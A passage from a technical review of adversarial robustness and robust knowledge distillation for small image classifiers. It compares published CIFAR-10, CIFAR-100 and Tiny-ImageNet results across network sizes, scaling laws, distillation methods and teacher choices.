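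They also offered a theoretical explanation. For networks whose weights stay close to their random starting values, they proved that the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is at most of order $\sqrt{mH}$, where $m$ is the width and $H$ the number of layers. This is only an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that the gradient itself grows with width. However, they also estimated the largest gradients near the training images during TRADES training, and these were generally larger in wider networks.

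The result from Wu and colleagues doesn't contradict the law of robustness. The law limits how smooth a network of a given size can be, while they studied the functions that training finds. A wide network can be smoother than a narrow one, but training may have to favor smoothness more strongly to achieve this.

For compression, this means that an experiment with one setting for all sizes can understate how much a small network loses. It can also overstate the loss. At $\beta = 18$, the best value for the widest network, the narrowest scored 47.02%, a full point below its own best. Using that score as the baseline would inflate the gain of any student compared with it.

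### Stronger attacks

Larger networks could also appear more robust only because the attacks are weak. In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers at several widths. Under PGD with a Euclidean limit of 1.0, the network of width 16 was 10.14 points more accurate than the network of width 1. Two repairs to the attack reduced the difference to 0.41 points.

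The cross-entropy gradient vanishes when a network is very confident, a problem Croce and Hein also identified. Lee and Chandrakasan found that this was the main reason accuracy under attack tended to be overestimated for wider networks. On images where the ordinary attack failed, they aimed at the second most likely class, which makes the loss large again. Their other, less important repair was to replace functions whose slope changes abruptly, such as ReLU, with smooth approximations when computing the gradient.

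However, Lee and Chandrakasan had trained these networks on unaltered images, with no defence against attacks. Their result undermines claims that size alone makes a normally trained network robust. Mądry and colleagues, for instance, had reported that larger networks resisted one-step attacks better even without adversarial training. The result is much weaker evidence about adversarially trained networks, because Lee and Chandrakasan did not repeat the width comparison on them. They did test their improved attack on one adversarially trained WideResNet, and the network's accuracy fell only from 65.58% to 64.82%.

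Wu and colleagues' results suggest that wider networks really are more robust under adversarial training. They tested their TRADES networks with several attacks at three values of $\beta$. Taking the best value for each width, the widest network led the narrowest by 8.4 points under PGD and by slightly more under the harder attacks: 9.6 under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a different loss, and 9.8 under FAB, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack.

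Under FAB, the narrowest network had a robust accuracy of 44.31% and the widest 54.06%. The narrowest network therefore reached 82% of the widest one's robust accuracy with about 1% of the parameters and no teacher. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the scores were 19.97% and 28.78%, a ratio of 69%. The lower ratio fits the idea that a harder task makes more use of capacity, although two datasets are weak evidence.

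Weak attacks can still distort comparisons between adversarially trained networks. Gowal and colleagues trained a 267-million-parameter network with MART, a variant of TRADES that gives extra weight to misclassified images. It scored 71.08% under twenty-step PGD but 60.63% under their stronger attacks. The ten-point gap came from gradient masking, but someone relying on the first figure could have attributed it to network size.

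### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts performance from quantities such as parameters, training images or computation. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 WideResNets on CIFAR-10. They varied the size from 36 to 266 million parameters, along with the loss, the activation function, the number of attack steps, the length of training and the use of generated images. They then divided the runs into 19 bands by the total arithmetic used in training, took the most robust network in each band, and fitted

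$$\text{AutoAttack accuracy} = C \times (\text{training operations})^{\alpha}$$

The fitted exponent was 0.01, so ten times the computation multiplies robust accuracy by $10^{0.01} \approx 1.023$, which would raise 60% to 61.4%. The fit explains about three quarters of the variation ($R^2 = 0.76$). The exponent doesn't measure the effect of size alone, because longer training and more attack steps also add computation. Debenedetti and colleagues also looked at the settings separately and found that the best predictors of robust accuracy were the use of generated images, the choice of loss and the number of parameters. Size mattered more when training included generated images.

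They also tried to reproduce a published 267-million-parameter network that had scored 63.58%, but theirs reached only 59.92% despite repeated checks of the code and settings. That 3.66-point gap is larger than the one between the smallest and largest networks in Gowal and colleagues' table, so comparing a small network from one laboratory with a large one from another is a poor way to measure the effect of size.

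Bartoldson and colleagues separated the effects of size and data. They trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images, usually showing each image once. Their main formula for the loss on the test set is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.23}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. $L$ is the TRADES loss. The fitted value of $A$ is 6.69. $B$ and $E$ depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones, and for the best generator they come to about 7.5 and 0.56. A second fit converts the loss to robust accuracy, at roughly 0.75 points for every 0.01 of loss.

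Their most robust network, WideResNet-94-16, has 366 million parameters and was trained on 500 million images, including repeats. Its AutoAttack accuracy of 73.71% was a record when they published it in 2024. For this network, the three terms of the formula are about 0.06 for size, 0.08 for data and 0.56 for the part that neither can reduce, and their total corresponds to an accuracy of about 74%. An infinitely large network trained on the same data would gain only about four points.

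The size term grows quickly for small networks. The table applies the formula to the sizes of several networks, assuming they all train on the same images.

| Parameters | Network of this size | Size term | Predicted loss of robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 366 million | WideResNet-94-16 | 0.059 | – |
| 79 million | WideResNet-82-8 | 0.085 | 2.0 points |
| 46 million | WideResNet-34-10 | 0.097 | 2.8 points |
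| 11 million | ResNet-18 | 0.136 | 5.8 points |
| 2.3 million | MobileNetV2 | 0.199 | 10.5 points |

The last row is an extrapolation, because the fit used only WideResNets, the smallest of which had 6 million parameters. It is probably also too optimistic. Bartoldson and colleagues left out networks below 100 million parameters that had trained on more than 10 million good images, because small networks underfit such large datasets. When their 6-million-parameter network trained on a lot of data, its loss was higher than the formula predicted. Including these runs hardly changed the fitted constants, so the formula still doesn't capture the underfitting.

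More data can make up for some of the lost size. At the time, the leading WideResNet had 267 million parameters and scored 70.69%. Bartoldson and colleagues' formulas implied that it was too large for its training budget. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training images, so a network with 79 million parameters can train on 3.4 times as many images with the same computation. They trained one without a teacher and with no more computation, and it was more robust than the larger network, scoring 71.59%.

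They also estimated that a network half the most efficient size can reach the same loss with only about 10% more training computation. The extra training is well worthwhile for anyone who trains a network once and runs it on millions of devices. But more training can't make up for every reduction in size, because extra data reduces only the data term in the formula. According to the formula, a network with fewer than about 12 million parameters could not match the 366-million-parameter one, however many images of this quality it was trained on. ResNet-18 is just below that size and MobileNetV2 is far below it.

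Larger language models are not consistently more robust unless they are trained against attacks. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters to classify text, then attacked them by adding a short string of tokens (words or pieces of words) to the input. When models judged whether film reviews were positive, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. But on spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness but more computation. Attackers had the advantage at every size studied, since doubling the computation for both attack and defense made attacks more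 successful. These attacks change the text itself instead of making tiny changes to pixels, so the numbers can't be applied to image classifiers.

### Too small to be robust, or too hard to train

Experiments that vary network size test only the weights that training found, so they can't show whether a small network is too small to be robust or whether training missed weights that would have made it robust. The scores of distilled students have the same limitation.

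Mądry and colleagues found that their tiny networks settled on giving the same answer for every image, and they attributed this to a lack of capacity. But a network large enough to do better could also get stuck there, because its first steps towards classifying digits may raise the loss on attacked images. One way to test this would be to start training with weak attacks and gradually strengthen them. If the network then learned to classify attacked digits, it must have been large enough, but if it failed again, both explanations would remain possible.

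A network's measured robust accuracy is therefore only a lower bound on what a network of that size can reach. If a network with half a million parameters scores 48%, different training might still raise it to 50%. Wu and colleagues raised the robust accuracy of their widest network from 54.18% to 56.43% by changing one number in the loss.

Accuracy under attack on the training images gives some indication of why a network isn't robust. If the network resists attacks on its training images but not on new ones, it is generalizing poorly, and more data may help. If it fails on the training images too, it is underfitting. Bartoldson and colleagues saw signs of underfitting in small networks trained on many images, so a shortage of data is an unlikely explanation there. But training accuracy doesn't show whether a network underfits because it has too few parameters or because the optimizer got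 stuck.

Increasing a network's size raises its capacity, but it also increases the arithmetic done per image and often makes the network easier to optimize if the added size is in width. Part of the benefit credited to extra parameters may therefore come from easier training. A cleaner test would keep the small architecture fixed and change only the training method, for example by replacing the true labels with a robust teacher's probabilities. Any improvement would show that the small network can be more robust than ordinary adversarial training makes it.

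## How close distilled students come to their teachers

Adversarial distillation can make small networks more robust than ordinary adversarial training does. It keeps the small architecture the same but replaces some or all of the true labels with a robust teacher's probabilities. On CIFAR-10, the best ResNet-18 students have reached about 54% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 46% to 50% for ResNet-18s trained without a teacher. It is harder to say how close the students come to their teachers, because the teachers score anywhere from 53% to 74%.

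### ARD

Goldblum and colleagues started with ordinary distillation, in which the student trains only on unaltered images and learns to match the teacher's probabilities. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 teacher had 44.46% accuracy under twenty-step PGD, and its MobileNetV2 student reached 38.21%. Students of larger teachers retained much less robustness. A WideResNet-34-10 with 56.61% robust accuracy produced a MobileNetV2 with 21.69%, and on CIFAR-100 a teacher with 28.36% robust accuracy produced a student with 1.30%.

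Their own method, Adversarially Robust Distillation (ARD), adds an attack on the student. Let $T(x)$ and $S(x)$ be the teacher's and student's probabilities for an image $x$ with true label $y$. As in standard adversarial training, the attack looks for the permitted image $x'$ that maximizes $\mathrm{CE}(S(x'), y)$. Training then minimizes

$$\alpha t^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T^t(x)\,\|\,S^t(x')\big) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(S^t(x),\,y\big)$$

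The KL term measures how far the student's prediction on the attacked image is from the teacher's prediction on the clean one, so it is small only if the two stay close despite the attack. The cross-entropy term is the usual classification loss on the clean image, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The temperature $t$ divides both networks' raw scores before they become probabilities, which spreads the probability over more classes. This also shrinks the gradients, and the factor $t^2$ compensates.

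Goldblum and colleagues set $\alpha = 1$ in most of their experiments. This removes the cross-entropy term, so the true labels affect only the attack. Lower values of $\alpha$ helped on harder tasks.

### RSLAD

Robust Soft Label Adversarial Distillation (RSLAD), the method of Zi and colleagues, removes the true labels from the attack as well. The attack maximizes $\mathrm{KL}(T(x)\,\|\,S(x'))$, and training minimizes

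$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x')\big)$$

The clean-image term now compares the student with the teacher instead of with the label. The attacked-image term is ARD's without the temperature, which Zi and colleagues found unnecessary with a robust teacher. Their best setting gave attacked images five times the weight of clean ones, although any ratio of 1:1 or higher did almost as well.

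Suppose the teacher and student both rate a picture of a cat as 70% cat, 20% dog and 10% deer. An attacker finds a change to the picture that keeps the student at 70% cat but shifts its other probabilities to 5% dog and 25% deer. This change doesn't raise the cross-entropy that ARD's attack maximizes, because cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class. RSLAD's attack instead maximizes the KL divergence between the teacher's and student's probabilities, which rises from 0 to 0.19. It can therefore find such changes, and training can correct the student's response to them.

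RSLAD also resembles TRADES, which Zi and colleagues describe as a network distilling itself. RSLAD puts a better network in the teacher's place.

They tested the two changes separately, with a ResNet-18 student and the TRADES-trained WideResNet-34-10 as teacher. A student trained with ARD for 300 epochs (passes through the training images) scored 49.70% under AutoAttack. Changing only the attack raised this to 50.35%, and changing only the training loss raised it to 49.94%. Changing both raised it to 51.49%, a larger gain than the two separate gains added together.

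In both ARD and RSLAD, the teacher never receives an attacked image, so its robustness can help the student only through the probabilities it gives to clean images. These probabilities matter a great deal. When Zi and colleagues used a normally trained teacher in RSLAD, the student scored 42.87%, less than a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training and no teacher. Smoothing the true labels by a fixed amount instead gave 47.88%. Soft labels alone are therefore not enough, and those from a normally trained teacher can do harm. Zi and colleagues point out that such a teacher concentrates its probability more heavily on the correct class.

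### Later methods

In RSLAD, the teacher's answer for the clean image is the target for every altered version of it. A robust teacher's own answer changes somewhat as the image changes, so this makes the student flatter than the teacher. In 2023, Huang, Chen and colleagues, in *Boosting Accuracy and Robustness of Student Models via Adaptive Adversarial Distillation*, proposed AdaAD, which runs the teacher on the altered image too:

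$$\min_S\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x+\delta)\,\|\,S(x+\delta)\big)$$

The search looks for the point where the student and teacher disagree most, and the student may well be correct at that point. This allows a much wider search. Huang and colleagues raised the limit on image changes during training from 8/255 to 32/255, and the student's AutoAttack accuracy, still measured at 8/255, rose from 51.37% to 54.23%. Every rival method they tried fell below 40% with the wider search. A change of 32/255 can alter an image so much that its original label is a poor target, but the teacher can still give a reasonable answer for the altered image.

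AdaAD takes longer to train with because every step of its attack needs a gradient from the teacher. On one graphics card, Lee and Chung measured 10.93 epochs an hour for RSLAD and 1.23 for AdaAD. At those speeds, 200 epochs take 18 hours with RSLAD and almost seven days with AdaAD. Memory use was 4.7 gigabytes with RSLAD and 26.8 with AdaAD. These differences apply only to training, and the finished student is the same size either way.

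IGDM (2025) adds a term to another method's loss, usually AdaAD's. If $z$ stands for a network's raw scores and $D$ for a measure of mismatch, the new term is

$$D\big(z_T(x+\delta)-z_T(x-\delta),\;\; z_S(x+\delta)-z_S(x-\delta)\big)$$

For small changes, $z(x+\delta)-z(x-\delta)$ is about twice the slope of the scores along $\delta$. The student therefore learns to match both the teacher's answers and how fast they change. Lee and Chung's method, SAAD, combines AdaAD with a similar term, averages the student's weights over training, and emphasizes images for which the teacher is uncertain about the attacked versions.

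All of these methods compare the networks one image at a time. *Adversarially Robust Distillation by Reducing the Student-Teacher Variance Gap* (Dong, Koniusz and colleagues, 2024) introduced STARSHIP, which also compares them across a whole batch by matching the correlations between the networks' internal features and the similarities between their predictions for different images. A variant, Ada-STARSHIP, uses AdaAD's search. In *Efficient Robustness for Small Models via Dual Adversarial Distillation with Hybrid Supervision* (2026), Zhao, Ng and colleagues combine fixed and adaptive teacher targets, using attacks of several strengths. They argue that fixed targets make the student too smooth, while adaptive ones require more computation and converge less reliably.

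### Retention, gap and gain

The table gives AutoAttack accuracy at a perturbation limit of 8/255. "Alone" is the best score the same paper reports for the student's architecture trained without a teacher. Retention is the student's score divided by the teacher's, and the gap and gain are in percentage points. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes of 64-by-64-pixel images, and its student is a slight variant of ResNet-18.

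| Dataset | Method | Student network | Teacher | Student | Alone | Retention | Gap | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | RSLAD | ResNet-18 | 53.08% | 51.49% | 49.50% | 97% | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | RSLAD | MobileNetV2 | 53.08% | 50.17% | 47.17% | 95% | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | AdaAD | ResNet-18 | 57.71% | 54.23% | 49.21% | 94% | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ada-STARSHIP | ResNet-18 | 61.03% | 54.47% | 48.90% | 89% | 6.6 | 5.6 |
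| CIFAR-10 | Ada-STARSHIP | MobileNetV2 | 61.03% | 52.62% | 47.15% | 86% | 8.4 | 5.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | SAAD | ResNet-18 | 63.38% | 50.35% | 46.46% | 79% | 13.0 | 3.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | SAAD | ResNet-18 | 73.71% | 50.34% | 46.46% | 68% | 23.4 | 3.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | SAAD | MobileNetV2 | 73.71% | 49.88% | 46.50% | 68% | 23.8 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | RSLAD | ResNet-18 | 30.03% | 26.70% | 23.94% | 89% | 3.3 | 2.8 |
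| CIFAR-100 | RSLAD | MobileNetV2 | 30.03% | 26.12% | 24.71% | 87% | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | STARSHIP | ResNet-18 | 31.13% | 29.30% | 24.58% | 94% | 1.8 | 4.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | SAAD | ResNet-18 | 42.66% | 27.58% | 22.32% | 65% | 15.1 | 5.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | SAAD | ResNet-18 variant | 31.30% | 23.42% | 13.33% | 75% | 7.9 | 10.1 |

On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18's retention fell from 97% with RSLAD to 68% with SAAD and its strongest teacher. The student's score hardly changed, from 51.49% to 50.34%, while the teacher's rose by more than 20 points. Even if SAAD's student had scored 51.49%, its retention would have been only 70%. On CIFAR-100, retention fell from 89% to 65% because the teacher improved from 30.03% to 42.66% while the student improved only from 26.70% to 27.58%.

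The gap between students and teachers has widened because large networks improved and distillation has not transferred the improvement to small ones. Distillation has not become worse, and small networks keep no less robustness than they did in 2021. The gap in clean accuracy has widened too. RSLAD's ResNet-18 scored 83.38% on unaltered images against its teacher's 84.92%, while SAAD's scored 84.27% against 93.68%.

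The most robust students in the table had teachers of middling strength, at 57.71% and 61.03%. The pattern also appears within a single method. SAAD's ResNet-18 reached 52.69% with the 57.71% teacher, over two points more than with the 73.71% one. Zi and colleagues had earlier tried six increasingly large teachers and found that student robustness rose and then fell. The best distilled ResNet-18 in the 2026 revision of Lee and Chung's paper, trained using IGDM with a 56.94% teacher, scored 53.45%, below the best results of 2023 and 2024.

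MobileNetV2 has a fifth of ResNet-18's parameters, yet with the same teacher and method on CIFAR-10 it scored only 0.5 to 1.9 points lower. The scaling law of Bartoldson and colleagues predicts a difference of about 4.7 points between networks of these sizes. They fitted that law to WideResNets trained on generated images, whereas these students had only CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Debenedetti and colleagues found that size mattered more when training included generated images, so a shortage of data may be holding both students near 50%.

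Dong and colleagues also tested larger photographs, using 100 classes of ImageNet. Their ResNet-34 teacher had 34.70% robust accuracy. The ResNet-18 student reached 33.18% and the MobileNetV2 student 32.87%, or 96% and 95% of the teacher's accuracy. These results show that the method works outside CIFAR, but they are little evidence about compressing a very large network, because a ResNet-34 is only modestly larger than a ResNet-18.

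### How much of the gain needs a large teacher

A positive gain shows that having a teacher helped, but the teacher need not be larger than the student. Dong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with TRADES, which scored 48.90%, and used STARSHIP to distill it into a second ResNet-18, which scored 52.42%. When the teacher was instead a WideResNet-28-10 that scored 61.03%, the student scored 53.78%.

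Distillation without any large network therefore accounted for 3.5 of the 4.9 points gained, and the larger and better teacher added the other 1.4. The gains for MobileNetV2 were similar. Distilling from another MobileNetV2 raised its score from 47.15% to 50.46%, and distilling from the WideResNet instead added a further 1.4 points.

Huang and colleagues saw a similar effect. Distilling a ResNet-18 from another ResNet-18 with AdaAD, combined with a rule that gives the teacher less weight where it is unreliable, raised AutoAttack accuracy from 47.69% to 50.19%. Much of distillation's benefit to a small network seems to come from better training, not from compressing something that only a large network had learned. Retention doesn't distinguish between the two, since the student in STARSHIP's ResNet-18 experiment has a retention of 107% although nothing was compressed.

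### What inflates the gains

In Goldblum and colleagues' best-known result, a MobileNetV2 distilled with ARD scored 50.22% under a twenty-step PGD attack, compared with 44.46% for its adversarially trained ResNet-18 teacher. The student's retention was 113% of the teacher's score, but the teacher was weak for its size. Zi and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18 scored 49.11% under the same kind of attack.

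The choice of attack can also change which method wins. In *DARD*, Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 with ARD and with standard adversarial training, and ARD was 1.0 point ahead under PGD but 0.9 points behind under AutoAttack. Huang and colleagues' AdaAD student, trained with the usual 8/255 search, led TRADES by 3.2 points under PGD but by 2.2 under AutoAttack. PGD doesn't always inflate a method's lead, however. RSLAD led TRADES by 2.3 points under both attacks in its original paper.

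Gradient masking is unlikely to explain the remaining gains. If it did, attacks that don't use gradients should succeed more often than attacks that do, but they succeeded less often. Under Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, RSLAD's ResNet-18 kept 57.90% accuracy, and SAAD's, trained with the 63.38% teacher, kept 58.61%. Both figures are well above the students' AutoAttack scores.

The measured gain from distillation depends on when training stops, because RSLAD's students show little robust overfitting. Over 300 epochs, the robust accuracy of Zi and colleagues' TRADES network fell from 49.50% at its best checkpoint to 47.59% at the last one, while that of RSLAD's student fell only from 51.49% to 51.32%. Distillation therefore gains 2.0 points when both networks stop at their best and 3.7 points when both run to the end. Resistance to overfitting is an advantage, but early stopping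 with a validation set provides most of it.

Lee and Chung's baselines look like last-checkpoint scores. Their ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training scores 40.85%, close to the 40.99% that Zi and colleagues found at the end of 300 epochs. The best checkpoint in Zi and colleagues' usual, shorter run scored 45.83%. Using last checkpoints would also affect the comparison between distillation methods. With the 73.71% teacher, RSLAD's student lost 5.44 points of PGD accuracy between its peak and the final epoch, while SAAD's lost 0.93. SAAD leads RSLAD by 6.2 points under PGD in the main results. If those are final-epoch scores, stopping both at their peaks would reduce the lead to about 1.7 points.

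SAAD also averages the student's weights over the later epochs, which the other methods in Lee and Chung's main comparison do not. Lee and Chung tested the effect of this by adding weight averaging to every method, using the 63.38% teacher. RSLAD's AutoAttack accuracy rose from 40.57% to 46.60%, and IGDM's from 44.76% to 48.18%. SAAD still did best, but its lead over IGDM fell from 5.6 points to 2.2, so well over half of that lead came from a technique that any of the methods could use. The gain in the retention table has the same weakness, because the TRADES network it is measured against did not use averaging.

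Baselines vary between laboratories even when the setup looks the same. Huang and colleagues and Lee and Chung both used RSLAD to distill a ResNet-18 from the same 57.71% teacher. Huang and colleagues got 48.66%, below their own TRADES network, while Lee and Chung got 50.58%. For AdaAD with the usual search limit, the two groups got 51.37% and 52.43%. These differences of one to two points are as large as many of the improvements reported for new methods, and much larger than the random variation within one laboratory. Dong and colleagues repeated their Ada-STARSHIP experiment on ten random splits and got 54.42% ± 0.16.

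Weak baselines can hide a lack of progress. In 2025, Zou and colleagues reported 47.75% robust accuracy for their ResNet-18 student, above both standard adversarial training (46.63%) and ARD (45.78%). But four years earlier, Zi and colleagues had published 49.19% for ARD and 51.49% for RSLAD, and their ResNet-18 trained with TRADES and no teacher had scored 49.23%.

A rough correction is to compare every ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10 with the strongest TRADES network in these papers, which scores 49.50%. The gains are 2.0 points for RSLAD, 4.7 for AdaAD, 5.0 for Ada-STARSHIP and 0.8 for SAAD with its strongest teacher. This comparison is unfair to SAAD, since Lee and Chung's setup seems to produce lower scores for every method. Still, it suggests that distillation from a well-chosen teacher can raise robustness on CIFAR-10 by up to about five points, while distillation from the most robust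 teacher available may raise it very little.

### More data instead of a teacher

Many of the strongest teachers get part of their robustness from training on generated images, which are usually not used to train their students. For instance, Dong and colleagues' 61.03% teacher trained on a mixture of real and generated images, while its students trained only on real ones in the main experiments. A small network might therefore benefit more from training on the teacher's data than from distillation.

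The public leaderboard RobustBench includes two networks trained without a robust teacher, using images from a diffusion model (a type of image generator). Lee and Chung list both among their possible teachers. A ResNet-18 that Sehwag and colleagues published in 2021 scores 55.54% under AutoAttack. A close variant of ResNet-18 that Gowal's group published the same year used 100 million generated images and scores 58.50%.

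Both beat every distilled student in the retention table. AdaAD's 54.23% was a record among ResNet-18s on RobustBench that used no additional data, up from 52.48%. AdaAD's result is 4.3 points below that of the network trained on 100 million images.

Gowal's group also trained a WideResNet-28-10 on 100 million generated images. This is the 63.38% teacher in the table, so the same large network can be compared with two small ones:

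| Small network | Source of help | Robust accuracy | Share of the large network's 63.38% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Distillation with SAAD, real images only | 50.35% | 79% |
| ResNet-18 variant | 100 million generated images, no teacher | 58.50% | 92% |

The variant has 12.55 million parameters, slightly more than ResNet-18's 11.17 million and about a third of the WideResNet's 36.48 million. The small difference from ResNet-18 can't plausibly account for 8 points. The comparison isn't a clean test of data against distillation, because the training recipes also differ in other ways. But it shows that a network of about this size can reach 92% of a much larger one's robustness without learning from it.

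The remaining gap of 4.9 points is larger than the roughly 2.2 points that Bartoldson and colleagues' formula predicts for networks of 12.55 and 36.48 million parameters trained on the same images. The formula doesn't capture underfitting in small networks, so it unsurprisingly underestimates the gap. For the same reason, MobileNetV2 might benefit less from 100 million images than ResNet-18 does.

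Distillation can be combined with extra data, since a teacher can label any number of generated images. Dong and colleagues added one million generated images while distilling from their 61.03% teacher. The scores below are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Real images only | With 1 million generated images | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 49.40% | 51.04% | +1.64 |
| RSLAD | 51.36% | 52.42% | +1.06 |
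| AdaAD | 52.36% | 53.08% | +0.72 |
| STARSHIP | 53.78% | 54.49% | +0.71 |
| Ada-STARSHIP | 54.47% | 55.75% | +1.28 |

The paper lists a change of 0.83 for Ada-STARSHIP, which is smaller than the difference between the scores it reports. For the other methods, the million images helped less where distillation already worked better, as one would expect if their benefits partly overlap. On CIFAR-100 the images hardly helped, adding only 0.1 to 0.4 points.

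The best of these students, at 55.75%, only just beats Sehwag and colleagues' network, which had no robust teacher. The experiment used a million images, twenty times as many as the CIFAR-10 training set but a hundredth of what Gowal's group used, so it may have been too small to show how well the combination can work.

Lee and Chung also found evidence that size isn't what limits these students. They used Sehwag and colleagues' 55.54% ResNet-18 to teach students with exactly the same architecture, which could in principle have matched the teacher perfectly by learning the same weights. The best of six distillation methods reached 49.69%. Since the students had enough parameters, the 5.9-point gap must come from the training method, the 50,000 training images, or both.

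Training one small network twice on the same 100 million images, once with true labels and once with a robust teacher's probabilities, would be an easy way to separate these. Dong and colleagues came closest, but all of their small networks had a teacher. Until someone runs the full comparison, the CIFAR-10 scores of distilled students are better evidence about learning from 50,000 images than about how much robustness fits into a ResNet-18.

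## Experiments that swap the teacher

Large robust networks have improved a great deal since 2021, but the ResNet-18 students distilled from them have not. To find out why, several groups varied the teacher while keeping the student and the distillation method fixed. The student's robust accuracy changed by as much as 11 points, and neither the teacher's robustness nor its size predicted the result well. Unless otherwise noted, the figures below are AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

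### Robust saturation

Zi and colleagues distilled a ResNet-18 from six teachers using RSLAD, which trains the student entirely on a robust teacher's probabilities. The teachers were ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers and three larger WideResNets (34-10, 34-20 and 70-16). The student's robustness rose with the teacher's size up to WideResNet-34-10, which has about four times as many parameters as the student, and then fell. They called this robust saturation. They suggested that the two largest teachers were too complex for the student to learn from, and recommended a moderately large teacher.

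With teachers smaller than WideResNet-34-10, the student could become more robust than its teacher, especially when the teacher was another ResNet-18. Zi and colleagues called this robust underfitting. One round of adversarial training doesn't give a network all the robustness its architecture allows, so a second round with the first network as teacher adds more. Dong and colleagues saw the same effect when one ResNet-18 taught another.

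The rise is better supported than the fall. The four smaller teachers are all TRADES networks, so they differ mainly in architecture and size. The two largest came from Gowal's group, which used a different training recipe. Size and recipe therefore change together at the peak, so the fall could come from either. The four TRADES teachers alone show only that a larger teacher helped, up to WideResNet-34-10.

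### Fifteen published teachers

Lee and Chung ran a larger test with 15 teacher networks from the RobustBench leaderboard. They distilled each one into ResNet-18 students using six methods: ARD, RSLAD, AdaAD, IGDM, IAD, and AKD. The last two adjust how much the student relies on its teacher. The table lists the teachers from largest to smallest.

| Teacher | Parameters | Teacher's accuracy | RSLAD student | Student average, six methods |
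|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 366 million | 73.71% | 44.07% | 43.17% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 70.69% | 47.38% | 46.40% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 65.87% | 48.89% | 48.18% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 64.20% | 50.94% | 50.20% |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 185 million | 57.71% | 50.58% | 50.34% |
| WideResNet-34-15 | 109 million | 60.41% | 49.89% | 48.84% |
| WideResNet-82-8 | 79 million | 71.59% | 47.59% | 46.51% |
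| WideResNet-34 variant | 68 million | 62.54% | 49.09% | 47.44% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 46 million | 56.94% | 52.21% | 51.87% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 67.73% | 49.07% | 48.10% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 63.38% | 41.08% | 42.05% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 61.55% | 42.28% | 41.81% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 59.53% | 49.56% | 48.50% |
| ResNet-18 variant | 13 million | 58.50% | 46.61% | 46.72% |
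| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 55.54% | 45.33% | 45.37% |

The most robust teacher, with 73.71% robust accuracy, produced an RSLAD student with 44.07%. The second least robust, with 56.94%, produced one with 52.21%, the best in its column. Lee and Chung's ResNet-18 scored 46.46% when they trained it with TRADES and no teacher. For five of the 15 teachers, including the most robust one, the six distillation methods averaged less than that.

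Across the 15 rows, the correlation between the teacher's accuracy and the student average is about −0.33, so the teacher's robustness accounts for only about a tenth of the variation. With so few teachers, a correlation this weak could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that robust teachers are bad teachers. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) extended the list to 19 teachers and reported a negative correlation in the main text, but its appendix describes the relationship as weak or negligible. The longer list includes all 15 of the earlier teachers, so it isn't independent confirmation.

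Teacher size is no better as a predictor. The correlation between the student average and the logarithm of the teacher's parameter count is about +0.2, so larger teachers did slightly better, if anything. The clearest example is a pair of almost equally robust teachers. A WideResNet-70-16 at 64.20% produced an RSLAD student at 50.94%, while a WideResNet-28-10 at 63.38% produced one at 41.08%. The first student did almost ten points better even though its teacher has seven times as many parameters. We would expect the opposite if students failed because their teachers were too large for them.

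In this pair, a very large teacher worked well and a much smaller one failed badly, but size may not be the reason, because the teachers also differ in training data and recipe. Both trained on images from a diffusion model, but the smaller teacher used 100 million of them, and the larger one's recipe also pasted patches of one picture into another.

The four WideResNet-28-10 teachers are the same size, but their student averages also vary, from 41.81% to 48.50%. Repeated runs of one method differ by only about half a point or less, so chance can't explain this 6.7-point range. It must come from differences in how the teachers were trained.

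These failures may be partly specific to CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, Lee and Chung used a WideResNet-28-10 from the group that trained the 70.69% teacher in the table. They classed this teacher as ineffective too, but all six existing methods beat TRADES with it, by 4.4 to 9.2 points. On CIFAR-100, with another teacher from that group, three of the six methods beat TRADES and three did worse. The large gains on Tiny-ImageNet may be partly due to a weak baseline, since TRADES reached only 13.33% there.

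### Teachers from the same source

Comparing teachers within one paper removes much of the variation in training recipe. Lee and Chung's list allows three such comparisons, and in each the larger teacher produced the less robust students.

- Doubling the width of a 34-layer WideResNet, which took it from 46 to 185 million parameters, lowered the student average by 1.5 points.
- Going from Bartoldson and colleagues' WideResNet-82-8 to their WideResNet-94-16 lowered it by 3.3 points.
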